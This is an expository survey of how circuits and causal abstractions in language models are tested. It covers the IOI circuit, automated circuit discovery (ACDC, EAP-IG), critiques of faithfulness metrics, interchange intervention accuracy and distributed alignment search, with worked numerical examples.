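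Wang and colleagues found these heads in roughly reverse order. They began at the output, where they used path patching to identify the three Name Movers and the two negative heads. To check that the Name Movers copy names in general, they took the residual stream at a name's position after the first MLP and passed it through a head's output weights. For the Name Movers, the name was among the top five tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

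The S-Inhibition Heads came next. The specially built sentences separated two signals in these heads' output: the position of the first "John", and the name "John" itself. A simple sum fitted the results, with a mean error of 7% of the normal logit difference:

$$\mathrm{LD} \approx 2.31\, S_{\text{pos}} + 0.99\, S_{\text{tok}}$$

Each $S$ is 1 when the signal is original and −1 when it is inverted, and $S_{\text{tok}}$ is 0 when the name is unrelated. The position signal has more than twice the weight of the name signal, so the step described as "remove the repeated name" mostly consists of avoiding the position where that name first appeared.

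Working backwards, Wang and colleagues next looked for what the S-Inhibition Heads read at the second "John". They found four heads, two attending to the first "John" and two to the token after it. The second pair behaved like induction heads, a type known from earlier work, which find an earlier occurrence of the current token and attend to what followed it. Induction heads depend on an earlier head that copies each token one place forward, and Wang and colleagues located two of these by path patching. They found three more heads by patching the S-Inhibition Heads' keys, and called them "fuzzy" because their attention was less selective. Finally, they identified the backup heads by ablating the Name Movers and choosing the eight unclassified heads whose direct effect then exceeded 2%, a cut-off they describe as arbitrary.

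The circuit's logit difference fell 0.46 short of the full network's 3.56, so it recovered 87% on the faithfulness test. Completeness was harder to check, because 26 heads have about 67 million subsets. Random subsets and whole classes of heads gave small mismatches between circuit and network. But a greedy search that built up $K$ step by step to maximise the mismatch reached 3.09, nearly all of the original logit difference. The sets it found mixed heads from several classes, and the researchers usually couldn't interpret them. Every head passed the minimality test, though some had an effect of only about 1%.

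Faithfulness alone is weak evidence for a circuit, as a smaller circuit shows. Wang and colleagues also tested 13 of the 26 heads, leaving out the negative, backup and fuzzy heads. This circuit fell only 0.1 short of the full network, closer than the 26-head circuit, probably because it ablates the two negative heads, which work against the right answer. But it did badly on the completeness tests, even with random subsets and whole classes of heads. Under the greedy search, both circuits did about equally badly.

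The 87% figure supports one part of the published explanation, that these heads produce most of the logit difference on these templates when averages replace the outputs of the other heads. Wang and colleagues got this result with every MLP intact, and the network cannot do the task when all the MLPs after the first are ablated.

The three-step algorithm depends on the roles in the table, which come from evidence other than the score. Shuffling the labels among the heads would not change the score. Path patching supports the links between classes. For the roles, Wang and colleagues examined attention patterns, ran the copying test and observed the heads on sequences of random tokens. The Name Movers and the two signals have the best support. For the Duplicate Token Heads, Wang and colleagues list checks that they skipped for lack of time, such as whether the heads' weights compare tokens.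 They also did not investigate how the Induction Heads provide a position signal, which is a different function from the one described in earlier work.

### Testing a set of paths

$F(M)$ and $F(C)$ are averages, so a circuit that does too well on some sentences and too badly on others can still look faithful when the two are compared. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues designed a test that compares outputs on each input. It also works on paths, which are more specific than heads.

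Take a small network that computes $f_1(f_0(x) + x) + f_0(x) + x$. The input $x$ reaches the output by four paths. Giving each path its own copy of the input leaves the function unchanged:

$$f_1(f_0(x_3) + x_2) + f_0(x_1) + x_0$$

A hypothesis names the important paths. To test it, one feeds the original input $x_r$ to the important paths and another input $x_c$ to all the others. If the hypothesis is right, the output should not change. With $G$ as the network, $G_H$ as the network under this treatment and $\delta$ as a measure of difference between two outputs, the score is

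$$\text{proportion explained} = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}[\delta(G(x_r), G_H(x_r, x_c))]}{\mathbb{E}[\delta(G(x_r), G(x_c))]}$$

A hypothesis strictly holds only if the numerator is zero on every input. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues found this too demanding for real networks, so they used the proportion instead.

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues applied the test to induction heads in a two-layer transformer without MLPs. When a text begins with "Nathan" and later reaches "N", these heads help to predict "athan". In the standard explanation, an early head records at each position which token came before, and the induction head attends to a position where the recorded token matches the current one. The researchers expressed this explanation as 15 paths through the model and measured the change in loss, which is higher when the model gives the actual next token a lower probability. On a scale where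 the hypothesis that the two induction heads do not matter scores zero, the standard explanation scored 28.2%.

They then added paths in three rounds:

1. Several early heads attend partly to their own position, so the induction heads could read the current token through them as well as directly. Adding these paths raised the score to 48.6%.
2. Some early heads attend to several recent tokens, which would allow matches on longer phrases. A window of three tokens gave 55.2%.
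3. The remaining errors clustered on words such as "Newport" that had appeared earlier in the text. One induction head seemed also to promote any token that tends to recur, whether or not the context matched. Paths for this habit brought the score to 73.5%.

A rising score is weak evidence on its own, because the hypothesis that every path matters scores 100% by definition. The third round has better support because the researchers also checked the habit on separate data. Before they added its paths, the hypothesis left about a quarter of the effect unexplained on tokens where induction helps, and more than half on tokens that repeat something from earlier in the text.

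The test measures sufficiency. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues give the example of a behaviour that several identical components decide by majority vote. Any set of paths that includes a majority of them explains 100% of the behaviour, so the test does not reveal the remaining components. Testing for completeness, as Wang and colleagues define it, would reveal them.

### Automating the search

Finding circuits by hand took months of patching, and GPT-2 small has 32,491 edges, counting each head's query, key and value inputs separately. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues, 2023) automated the search with an algorithm called ACDC, which takes a set of clean inputs, a set of corrupted inputs and a threshold $\tau$.

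1. Start with the full graph and visit its nodes from the output back to the input.
2. At each node, take one incoming edge and replace what it carries with its value from the corrupted input.
3. Measure how far the output probabilities now lie from the full network's, using the KL divergence, which is zero for identical distributions and grows as they differ.
4. If this raises the divergence by less than $\tau$, remove the edge for good. Otherwise put it back.
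5. Repeat until every edge has had its turn.

On the Greater-Than task, the model reads "The war lasted from 1517 to 15" and should continue with a number above 17. ACDC kept 68 edges, all of which earlier researchers had found by hand. These edges covered all five component types in the hand-found circuit.

Each removal changes the conditions for the next, so the order in which ACDC tests edges can change the result, and Conmy and colleagues found one case where it did. With an OR gate, for example, ACDC removes whichever input it tests first, because the other is enough to produce the output, and then has to keep the second. The resulting circuit is faithful but incomplete.

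ACDC still runs the network once for every edge. Edge attribution patching (EAP) estimates all the effects at once from two forward passes and one backward pass, which computes gradients. For an edge from node $u$ to node $v$, the estimated change in the loss $L$ is

$$(z'_u - z_u)^\top \nabla_v L$$

where $z_u$ and $z'_u$ are the outputs of $u$ on the clean and the corrupted input, and $\nabla_v L$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the input of $v$. Here $L$ is simply the task's measure with its sign reversed.

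The estimate fails where the gradient is zero. Suppose the task's measure is the smaller of $a$ and 1, and corruption moves $a$ from 2 to 0, so the measure falls from 1 to 0. At $a = 2$, a small change in $a$ doesn't affect the measure, so the gradient is zero and EAP gives the edge a score of zero. Hanna and colleagues' version, EAP-IG (for "integrated gradients"), averages the gradient over several blends of the original and corrupted inputs. With five steps, $a$ takes the values 0.4, 0.8, 1.2, 1.6 and 2, the gradients are 1, 1, 0, 0 and 0, and their average is 0.4. Multiplying this by the change in $a$, −2, gives −0.8, which is close to the true change of −1 in the measure.

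Hanna and colleagues then build a circuit of a chosen size by greedily adding high-scoring edges and discarding those that lead nowhere. They measure its faithfulness with an actual intervention, running the circuit with real corrupted activations everywhere else, so the approximation affects only which circuit they propose. On six tasks in GPT-2 small, EAP-IG's circuits were at least as faithful as EAP's. Circuits built from exact patching scores were sometimes more faithful than both.

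### Circuits planted in advance

A circuit found by hand is a doubtful standard for testing other methods, since the people who found it may have missed something. Tracr, which compiles short programs into transformer weights, provides a better standard because the correct circuit is known from the program. Conmy and colleagues tested ACDC on two compiled models, one that reverses a list and one that reports what fraction of the tokens so far are "x". ACDC recovered both circuits perfectly at any threshold when it replaced activations with zeros, but did poorly on both when it replaced them with activations from corrupted inputs.

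Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, traced the failure to the reference circuits used to score the methods. In the "x" model, one edge of the reference circuit carries information that the program uses only for the tokens' positions. Positions are the same for every input, so substituting a value from another input replaces this information with an identical copy, and the edge appears to do nothing. Substituting zeros erases the information and breaks the model. With reference circuits defined for substitution from other inputs, all three discovery methods they compared recovered both circuits perfectly.

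Even when every line of a network's program is known, which edges belong to "the circuit" depends on the ablation. Perfect scores on Tracr models are also a modest achievement. These models are tiny and are compiled rather than trained, so they may lack the backup and opposing heads that make the IOI circuit difficult.

### The same circuit under other ablations

Miller and colleagues compared the methods of seven well-known papers and found that no two had tested their circuits in the same way. They then varied the test for the IOI circuit, whose published score of 87% came from replacing whole heads with averages at specific positions. Ablating single edges instead gave much higher scores, with a median well over 100%. This is awkward because the edge-level test best fits Wang and colleagues' description of their circuit, which is in terms of edges and positions. Scores were lower when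 the replacement values came from other sentences rather than averages, and when ablation was applied at every position rather than specific ones.

The score also depends on whether the averaging is done before or after dividing. Suppose the full network has logit differences of 4 and 1 on two sentences and the circuit has 2 on both. Dividing the circuit's average by the network's gives 80%. Dividing for each sentence gives 50% and 200%, which average to 125%. Wang and colleagues used the first method, and Miller and colleagues found that the second gives substantially higher scores for the IOI circuit. Scores on single sentences ranged widely, and a few reached tens of thousands of percent, presumably where the full network's logit difference was close to zero.

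Miller and colleagues argue that the choice of ablation partly defines which circuit is being tested for. Replacing activations with zeros tests for a circuit that includes the decision to output a name at all, while replacing them with averages over similar sentences tests for one that picks the right name when a name should come next. This answers part of the objection by explaining why the two methods should give different results, but it gives no reason to prefer one order of averaging or to accept a score well above 100%.

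### Formal tests of published circuits

Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, replaced the single score with statistical tests that a circuit can fail. They set three strict ones:

- **Equivalence:** on a random input, the circuit and the full network are about equally likely to score higher.
- **Independence:** with the circuit ablated, the remaining network's score has no statistical relation to the full network's.
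- **Minimality:** removing any edge of the circuit does more damage than removing an edge from a random path added to the circuit.

Both Tracr circuits passed all three tests. A circuit for induction in a small transformer passed independence and minimality, and one for completing Python documentation passed only minimality. The two GPT-2 small circuits, for IOI and Greater-Than, failed all three tests.

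The equivalence test measures how often the circuit falls short of the full model, but not by how much, so a circuit whose logit difference was always 0.01 too low would fail it. The IOI circuit's failure is therefore compatible with its recovering 87% of the model's logit difference.

The minimality result is compatible with Wang and colleagues' finding that every head contributes, because the tests differed. Shi and colleagues removed edges, rather than heads, from an otherwise intact circuit. Wang and colleagues could first ablate other heads that might compensate for the one they were testing, so a redundant part passes their test but fails Shi and colleagues' stricter one. Shi and colleagues could remove about 20% of the IOI circuit's edges, and about half of the Greater-Than circuit's, with little effect on faithfulness.

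The same paper also contains the best evidence in favour of the circuits. Both GPT-2 circuits were significantly more faithful than random circuits containing 90% of the network's edges, so they are very far from arbitrary selections.

### Inputs where the circuit fails

Averages also hide the worst cases. *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation* (uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) paired each of 1,000 IOI sentences with each of 1,000 corrupted ones, ran the circuit on all one million pairs and measured the KL divergence from the full network's output. The mean was 5.15 and the maximum 14.64. If the full network were certain of one name, a divergence of 5.15 would mean the circuit gave that name a probability of about 0.6%.

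In the worst pair, Tiffany and Sean go to the house and Sean gives a basketball to someone. The full network's top answer was "Tiffany" and the circuit's was "them". Six of the ten worst pairs involved a kiss or a necklace, and uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso suggest that parts of the network outside the circuit become active when the object is romantic. Ten pairs are weak evidence, especially since several share the same clean sentence and the dataset has only eight objects.

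The average KL divergence is high partly because the test is demanding. The corrupted sentence could have a different place and object, whereas earlier tests kept these the same. KL divergence also covers the whole vocabulary, so an answer of "them" counts as a serious failure even if "Tiffany" still outscores "Sean". Matching the places and objects improved the average, but the worst cases remained. In some of them the circuit confidently repeated the subject or took a name from the corrupted sentence, which is an error whichever metric is used. The Greater-Than circuit did much better, and even on its ten worst pairs its top answer was the same as the full network's.

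### Whether a search finds the same circuit twice

These studies tested fixed circuits, while *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (Méloux, Portet and Peyrard, 2025) tested the search for circuits. It treats a discovered circuit as an estimate from a sample of inputs, which should come with a margin of error.

They first patched every edge of GPT-2 small exactly, one input at a time. An edge's effect typically varied across inputs by about half its average size. EAP's estimates of the same effects varied by more than their average. So part of the instability comes from the network itself, and EAP's approximation adds more.

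They then drew 100 new datasets from the original one, sampling with replacement, and ran the whole search on each. They compared pairs of circuits using the Jaccard index, which is the number of edges the two circuits share divided by the number that appear in at least one of them. The index averaged 0.561 across three tasks and three models of up to about a billion parameters. Two circuits of equal size with that index share about 72% of their edges. Newly generated examples and paraphrased prompts gave more consistent circuits, with an index of around 0.8.

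Changing the settings of the search had larger effects. Méloux and colleagues compared seven variants of EAP and EAP-IG on the Greater-Than task in a small Llama model. One variant selected 28 edges and another 17, and each circuit gave a different answer from the full network on about 20% of inputs. The Jaccard index between the two circuits was 0.098. On IOI the index fell as low as 0.071, but this figure is less meaningful because the circuits were poor. They had between 3 and 12 edges and gave a different answer from the full network on at least 69% of inputs.

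Méloux and colleagues say the unstable results could mean that several different circuits explain the behaviour equally well, or only that the sample was too small and the estimates too noisy. They also concede that the Jaccard index treats all edges alike, so a core set of edges could be stable while the others change. They tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable only if the average index exceeds 0.8 over at least 100 resampled datasets, and their own average is well below that.

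### Curves over circuit sizes and the state of discovery in 2026

Several of these disputes each concern one circuit of one size, but researchers choose that size and can usually raise the score by adding edges. Hanna and colleagues therefore plot faithfulness against the number of edges, from 30 up to 1,000 or more. They look for circuits that recover at least 85% of the behaviour with 1–2% of the edges. The curve shows how faithfulness changes as the circuit grows, and readers can use it to compare two methods without first agreeing on a cut-off.

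*Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models* (Owusu, Wiegreffe and Feldman, 2026) used EAP-IG to study anchoring, in which an irrelevant number in the prompt pulls a later estimate towards it. The study covered four Qwen and Llama models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, about 60 times the size of GPT-2 small, and summarised each curve by the area beneath it, where 1 is the maximum. EAP-IG scored between 0.915 and 0.971. Methods that select whole components instead of edges scored at most 0.714.

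The area is weaker evidence for small circuits than it looks. It is computed over the fraction of edges kept, from 0 to 1, so circuits with up to 10% of the edges can contribute at most 0.1 to the total. A method that recovered nothing with 2% of the edges and everything with 5% would still have an area of 0.965. Owusu and colleagues also count any score above 1 as 1, so the area doesn't show when a circuit exaggerates the behaviour. The area is useful for ranking methods, but a claim about a sparse circuit should be supported by the value of the curve at that circuit's size.

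They also tested whether circuits worked outside the setting that produced them, which a single faithfulness score cannot show. Within a model, circuits found with low anchors worked well for high anchors and vice versa. Sparse circuits transferred less reliably between a base model and its instruction-tuned version, although the high-scoring edges stayed in broadly the same layers.

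## Claims that a network implements a high-level causal model

To test the three steps that Wang and colleagues attribute to their circuit, researchers would have to write them as a small causal model, make matching interventions on that model and the network, and check whether the two give the same answers.

### When a small model abstracts a network

Geiger and colleagues define what it takes for one causal model to abstract another. Call the network $\mathcal{L}$, for low-level, and the small model $\mathcal{H}$, for high-level. An alignment between them has two parts:

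1. A partition of the network's variables. Each high-level variable $X$ gets its own group of network variables, $\Pi_X$, and no two groups overlap. Any network variables left over go into a group that the high-level model ignores.
2. A map $\pi_X$ for each high-level variable, which translates the values of the group $\Pi_X$ into a value of $X$. The map can be undefined for values that never occur.

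Together the maps translate a complete state of the network into a state of the high-level model. Call this translation $\tau$. They also translate interventions: setting the group $\Pi_X$ to the values $z$ becomes setting $X$ to $\pi_X(z)$. Call this second translation $\omega$. Then $\mathcal{H}$ is a constructive abstraction of $\mathcal{L}$ under the alignment if, for every intervention $i$ that $\omega$ can translate,

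$$\tau(\mathcal{L}_i) = \mathcal{H}_{\omega(i)}$$

where the subscript means the state a model reaches after the intervention. On the left, one intervenes on the network, lets it run and translates the result. On the right, one translates the intervention first and then applies it to the high-level model. Both routes must give the same value for every high-level variable. One mismatch is enough to refute the claim under that alignment, though another alignment may still work.

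Geiger and colleagues show that any alignment breaks down into three operations: ignoring some variables, merging others into groups, and merging values that make no difference. They illustrate the last with an example from the philosopher Stephen Yablo. If a bird has learned to peck at anything red, it is misleading to say that it pecked at a target because the target was crimson, since it would have pecked at a scarlet one too. A good high-level variable merges crimson and scarlet into the single value "red".

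Researchers rarely know the maps for the intermediate variables in advance. They can construct these maps by running both models on the same input and taking the activations in the group to mean whatever value the high-level variable took. This method gives no high-level meaning to an arbitrary list of numbers written into the network, so the tests use interchange interventions, which set a variable to the value it would take on another input.

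### Are two pairs alike?

Geiger and colleagues work through a task called hierarchical equality. The input is a row of four shapes, each a pentagon, a triangle or a square. The answer is True if the first two shapes are the same and the last two are the same, or if the shapes differ within both pairs. For example, two pentagons followed by two triangles give True, as does a pentagon and a square followed by a triangle and a square. Two pentagons followed by a triangle and a square give False.

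The obvious algorithm is a tree with two intermediate variables:

$$Y_1 = [X_1 = X_2], \qquad Y_2 = [X_3 = X_4], \qquad Z = [Y_1 = Y_2]$$

Each bracket is True if the equality inside it holds and False otherwise, and $Z$ is the answer.

Geiger and colleagues also chose the weights of a small network by hand so that it would follow this tree. Each shape enters as two numbers: (0.012, −0.301) for a pentagon, (−0.812, 0.456) for a square and (0.682, 0.333) for a triangle. Four neurons in the first layer subtract the first two shapes from each other, in both directions, and replace negative results with zero. Their sum is the distance $d_1$ between the two shapes, which is zero only if the shapes are the same. Four other neurons do this for the second pair and sum to $d_2$. The rest of the network computes a score,

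$$s = |d_1 - d_2| - (1-\varepsilon)(d_1 + d_2)$$

where $\varepsilon$ is a small positive number. If both pairs are equal, $s$ is 0. If only one is, $s$ is $\varepsilon$ times the other pair's distance, which is positive. If neither is, $s$ is negative for these shapes. A positive score therefore has to mean False, and anything else True. (The paper's figure attaches this score to True, which would reverse every answer.)

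The alignment assigns the first four neurons to $Y_1$ and the other four to $Y_2$, and leaves out the second layer. Four zeros in either group mean that its variable is True. The six ordered pairs of different shapes produce six different activation patterns, all of which mean False.

The base input is a pentagon, a pentagon, a triangle and a square, and the source input is a square, a pentagon, a triangle and a triangle. The table shows the effect of copying values from the source run into the base run, with $\varepsilon = 0.1$.

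| Taken from the source | $Y_1$, $Y_2$ | Algorithm's answer | $d_1$, $d_2$ in the network | Score | Network's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | True, False | False | 0, 1.617 | 0.162 | False |
| $Y_2$ | True, True | True | 0, 0 | 0 | True |
| $Y_1$ | False, False | True | 1.581, 1.617 | −2.842 | True |
| Both | False, True | False | 1.581, 0 | 0.158 | False |

The base and the source both give False on their own, but swapping either variable alone gives True. If the second group of neurons had carried the final answer, copying their values from one False run into another would have left the answer at False.

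A full check covers every input and every swap. With three shapes in four places, there are $3^4 = 81$ inputs. Setting one of the intermediate variables takes a base and one source, which can be chosen in $81^2 = 6{,}561$ ways. Setting both takes a base and two sources, which can be chosen in $81^3 = 531{,}441$ ways. Geiger and colleagues confirm in code that the network and the algorithm agree in every case.

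### What the high-level model adds to a component effect

The swap of $Y_2$ is ordinary activation patching. Someone could patch the same four neurons without considering the tree and find that the answer changes for 4/9 of all pairs of inputs, which would be a correct component-effect claim. The algorithm also implies that these are the pairs where the third and fourth shapes match in one input but not in the other.

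With only two possible answers, this is all a prediction can add. It becomes more specific when the output can take many values. Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025), in *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*, trained GPT-2 small to add three numbers between 1 and 10. Partway through, the network might hold one of the numbers, the sum of two of them, or the total. Take 4 + 2 + 8 as the base and 3 + 9 + 5 as the source, and call the three numbers $X$, $Y$ and $Z$. Each hypothesis about what the swapped activations hold leads to a different answer:

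| The swapped activations hold | Predicted output |
|---|---|
| $X$ | 3 + 2 + 8 = 13 |
| $Y$ | 4 + 9 + 8 = 21 |
| $Z$ | 4 + 2 + 5 = 11 |
| $X + Y$ | 12 + 8 = 20 |
| $Y + Z$ | 4 + 14 = 18 |
| $X + Z$ | 8 + 2 = 10 |
| $X + Y + Z$ | 17 |

A patch that merely moved the output away from 14 would fit all seven. An output of 20 would fit only one.

Geiger and colleagues show that ablation and circuit tests are also cases of causal abstraction, but with a very simple high-level model. Its three variables are the input, the output and a switch that records whether the ablation took place. When the switch is on, the output is the damaged behaviour the researchers expected or, for a circuit, the behaviour that should survive. No variable stands for a repeated name or a partial sum. They conclude that ablation can establish whether a network uses a concept but not how.

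### Interchange intervention accuracy

Few trained networks would pass the exact test, so researchers count how often it succeeds. Let $D$ be a set of pairs, each with a base $b$ and a source $s$. For a single variable $X$, the interchange intervention accuracy is

$$\mathrm{IIA} = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{(b,s)\in D} \mathbb{1}\big[\mathcal{L}_{\Pi_X \leftarrow s}(b) = \mathcal{H}_{X \leftarrow s}(b)\big]$$

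The subscripts mean that the group $\Pi_X$, or the variable $X$, takes the value it has on the source. The indicator $\mathbb{1}$ is 1 if the two outputs match after translation and 0 if they don't. When the base and the source are always the same input, no value changes, so IIA equals accuracy on the task.

IIA is a special case of a graded definition from Geiger and colleagues, which leaves three things open: how to measure the similarity of two states, how likely each intervention is, and how to summarise the results. IIA scores a match of outputs as 1, draws from a chosen set of interchange interventions and takes the average. One could use the logit difference instead of a match, or report the worst case instead of the average. Geiger and colleagues suggest the choice should depend on the purpose, since safety may require a perfectly faithful account on some inputs and not on others.

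How to interpret an IIA depends on the set of interventions. In the task with shapes, 5/9 of the swaps of $Y_2$ should leave the answer unchanged, so aligning $Y_2$ with neurons that do nothing would give an IIA of 56%. An IIA means little without such a baseline. Méloux and colleagues explain that a score of 1 for every variable indicates that all possible interventions have the same effect in both models. But IIA compares only outputs, while the exact definition also covers the intermediate variables, so a wrong model can still get a perfect score.

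### Learning the alignment

We know which neurons correspond to each variable in the network built by hand, but not in a trained network. Finding them is hard because there are far too many groups of neurons to try one by one, and a variable may not correspond to any group of neurons.

Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, demonstrate the second problem with a tiny network that computes AND. It takes two inputs, each 0 or 1, and rotates them by 20 degrees to get two hidden values:

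$$h_1 = x_1\cos 20° - x_2\sin 20°, \qquad h_2 = x_1\sin 20° + x_2\cos 20°$$

The output is True if $h_1 + h_2 - 1.8$ is above zero, which happens only for the input (1, 1). The natural high-level model has one variable for each input, and a first guess aligns the first variable with $h_1$. One test of this alignment uses (0, 1) as the base and (1, 1) as the source. In the high-level model, setting the first variable to its source value makes both variables true, so the output should be True. In the network, $h_1$ becomes 0.60 while $h_2$ stays at 0.94. The sum is then −0.26, so the output is False and the test fails.

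The problem is the choice of coordinates, because each neuron carries a mixture of both inputs. Rotating the hidden values back by 20 degrees recovers the two inputs as separate coordinates. Swapping the first of these and rotating forward again gives $h_1 = 0.60$ and $h_2 = 1.28$. The output is now 0.08, which means True, as predicted.

Distributed alignment search (DAS) learns such a rotation. It works as follows:

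1. Choose a high-level model, the variable to look for, a place in the network such as one layer, and the number of dimensions $k$ that the variable may occupy.
2. Draw pairs of base and source inputs. For each pair, apply the interchange intervention to the high-level model and record the output. This is the answer the network should give.
3. Run the network on both inputs and save the activation vectors, $h_b$ and $h_s$, at the chosen place.
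4. Replace the base vector with $h_b + RR^\top(h_s - h_b)$. Here $R$ is a matrix whose $k$ columns are perpendicular directions of length 1. The formula copies the source's values along those directions and leaves the base's values along all others.
5. Let the rest of the network run, and compare its output with the recorded answer.
6. Adjust $R$ by gradient descent to reduce the error, and repeat. The weights of the network stay fixed, and so does the high-level model.

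The final interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) measures how well the learned directions serve as the variable. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) describes the method as activation patching in a transformed basis.

Geiger and colleagues applied DAS to networks they had trained on hierarchical equality, with random vectors in place of shapes. They compared three high-level models, all of which solve the task perfectly. One has variables for both equality relations, one has a variable only for the first pair's relation, and one stores only the identity of the first object and does all the computation in the last step. In the first layer, the highest IIA was 1.00 for both relations, 0.99 for the first relation alone and 0.52 for the first object, where chance is about 0.50. The best alignment of both relations with whole neurons had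 an IIA of 0.73. In the second layer, the highest IIA for both relations was 0.67, presumably because the network had already begun to combine them.

The perfect score came from a layer of 16 neurons in which each of the two variables had eight dimensions, so the alignment used the whole layer. With two dimensions per variable, the IIA was still 0.97, which is more informative because the alignment used only four of the 16 dimensions. Both figures are the best of three runs and were measured on the same pairs used to train the rotation.

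The same paper gives a reason to look inside a variable after finding it. The researchers trained BERT, an early language model from Google, to judge whether one sentence implies another that differs by a single word. "In a taxi" implies "in a car", but negation reverses the direction, so "not playing instruments" implies "not playing sitars". A high-level model with one variable for negation and another for whether the first word entails the second reached an IIA of 1.00 at layer 9.

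They then learned a second rotation within the subspace they had found for entailment, to test whether part of it stored the identity of one of the words. It did, with an IIA of up to 0.98. The network was evidently storing both words, so an intervention that transferred them also transferred the relation between them. The entailment result therefore doesn't establish that BERT had computed the relation by layer 9. The same test scored 0.51 on the equality networks, so those networks seem to have computed the relation and discarded the objects.

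DAS is so flexible that it can also find structure that training did not create. In untrained networks, it could not raise IIA above chance when the hidden layer was small, but IIA rose as the hidden layer grew to many times the size of the input. Deciding how much freedom the search should have is even harder if the alignment may be non-linear.

### The price-range study of 2023

The first large test of DAS was on Alpaca, a 7-billion-parameter model that Stanford researchers had trained to follow instructions. In *Interpretability at Scale*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2023) asked it to say yes if an amount of money lay between two given prices and no otherwise. Alpaca answered correctly 85% of the time when the two prices were between $2.50 and $7.50 apart.

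They used a version called Boundless DAS, which also learns how many dimensions a variable needs. Ordinary DAS would have needed a separate search for every possible size. Boundless DAS multiplies the rotated coordinates by a mask with soft edges, moves the edges by gradient descent and gradually sharpens them until each coordinate is either included or excluded. The variables it found each took up about 5–10% of the vector.

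Wu and colleagues wrote down four high-level models. Each solves the task without errors.

| High-level model | Intermediate variables | Highest IIA | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left boundary | Is the amount above the lower price? | 0.90 | about 0.50 |
| Left and right boundary | The same, and is the amount below the upper price? | 0.86 | about 0.50 |
| Mid-point distance | The mid-point between the prices | 0.70 | about 0.60 |
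| Bracket identity | The two prices, as one interval | 0.72 | about 0.60 |

The baseline comes from replacing the learned rotation with a random one. It differs between high-level models because swaps change the answer more often in some than in others. Alpaca's accuracy of 0.85 is a rough ceiling, since the high-level models never make mistakes and Alpaca does. Scores can slightly exceed it when a swap happens to put the network in a better state.

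Suppose the base question is whether $1.00 is between $2.00 and $6.00, and the source question is whether $5.00 is between $3.00 and $7.00. The correct answer to the base question is no, but the models predict different answers after the swap. If the swapped activations hold "above the lower price", the base receives True from the source, and the answer should change to yes because $1.00 is below $6.00. If they hold the mid-point, the base receives $5.00, which is $4.00 from the amount, so the answer should stay no. It should also stay no if they hold the interval from $3.00 to $7.00.

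The results clearly favour the boundary checks. They don't distinguish between the two boundary models, but there is no need to, because ignoring the second variable of the larger model gives the smaller one. The case against the other two models is weaker, because Wu and colleagues searched only from the first digit of the amount onwards. The two prices come earlier in the prompt, so Alpaca could store an interval or a mid-point at a position they didn't search.

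The tests on new material are more convincing than the maximum scores. Wu and colleagues learned an alignment for the left boundary with the range fixed at $5.49 to $8.49, then applied it unchanged to $2.51 to $5.51. The IIA was 0.94 on the first range and 0.95 on the second. The score for the two-boundary model fell only to 0.83 when they put irrelevant text before the instruction or asked for "True" and "False" instead of "Yes" and "No". A learned direction that merely pushed the output towards the word "Yes" should have failed when the answer words changed.

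The researchers ran the same search on an untrained network with the same architecture. Some alignments reached 69%, about the same as always giving the most frequent answer. They could just as well find directions that made this network output "dog" and "give". All of these alignments fell to 0% on the new material, so the transfer tests distinguished real structure from chance where IIA alone might not have.

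On 1,000 questions that Alpaca got wrong, the two-boundary model still had an IIA of 0.71, and the highest scores appeared in much the same places as before. Wu and colleagues suggest that Alpaca uses the same mechanism for these questions and narrowly misses the right output. A high-level model that also predicted the mistakes could in principle reach an IIA of 1, but theirs describes only the correct solution.

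### Models that fit only some of the inputs

Outside such favourable cases, many scores are intermediate. Pîslar and colleagues ask how to interpret an IIA of 70%. The high-level model might be mostly right, it might be misleading but happen to agree with the network fairly often, or it might be exactly right for some inputs and wrong for the rest. If swaps succeed only when both inputs belong to the group that the high-level model describes correctly, an IIA of 70% would mean that this group contains about 84% of the inputs.

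Their network for adding three numbers shows this kind of partial fit. They used DAS to look for each of the seven quantities in the table above in every layer, allowing 256 dimensions for each. The three numbers were all separately present up to layer 4, but only the total was present by layer 11. Between those layers, each partial sum fitted some of the time. $X + Y$ fitted better than the other two sums, probably because GPT-2 processes text from left to right, so it has access to $X$ but not $Z$ when it processes $Y$.

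The total fitted perfectly in every layer, even those where the network had added nothing yet. This shows only that 256 dimensions are enough to carry everything that affects the answer, so copying them from the source produces the source's answer. Pîslar and colleagues call this the trivial model because it is always accurate but does not specify the steps that lead to the answer.

An earlier approach, in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021), was to search for the largest set of inputs on which a high-level model holds without exception. Pîslar and colleagues consider this too rigid, since a single failed swap rules out a set. They also see no reason why one model should cover every input. Their proposal combines several:

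1. For each candidate model, try every pair of inputs in both directions and record how many of the two swaps succeed.
2. Rank the inputs by their successes, and add them to a group one at a time for as long as the group's IIA stays above a chosen threshold.
3. Keep the model with the largest group, set its inputs aside and repeat with the others.
4. Assign whatever remains to the trivial model.

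The combined model activates different variables depending on the input. Its strength is the share of inputs not assigned to the trivial model, and interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) measures its faithfulness. Increasing strength can reduce faithfulness. If every input is assigned to the trivial model, the combined model is perfectly faithful but has no strength. Assigning every input to a single algorithm gives full strength but risks many failed swaps.

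In layer 7 of the addition network, combinations covered more inputs than any single model when the threshold was between 0.9 and 1. The figures are clearer for a second task, in which GPT-2 small evaluates logical expressions such as NOT (NOT A AND B). One can evaluate the inside first and then apply the outer NOT, or use De Morgan's laws to push the outer NOT inwards and get A OR NOT B. At layer 10, when every swap had to succeed, single models covered at most about half of the 64 possible inputs, while some combinations covered 75% and one covered 88%. The 88% combination joined a model that stores the operator in front of the first term with one that stores that term after both operators have acted on it, which is a step from the De Morgan route.

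At a threshold of 0.8, every candidate, alone or combined with others, covered all 64 inputs. An IIA of 0.8 on this task is therefore no evidence for one algorithm over another, and the result depends heavily on the choice of threshold.

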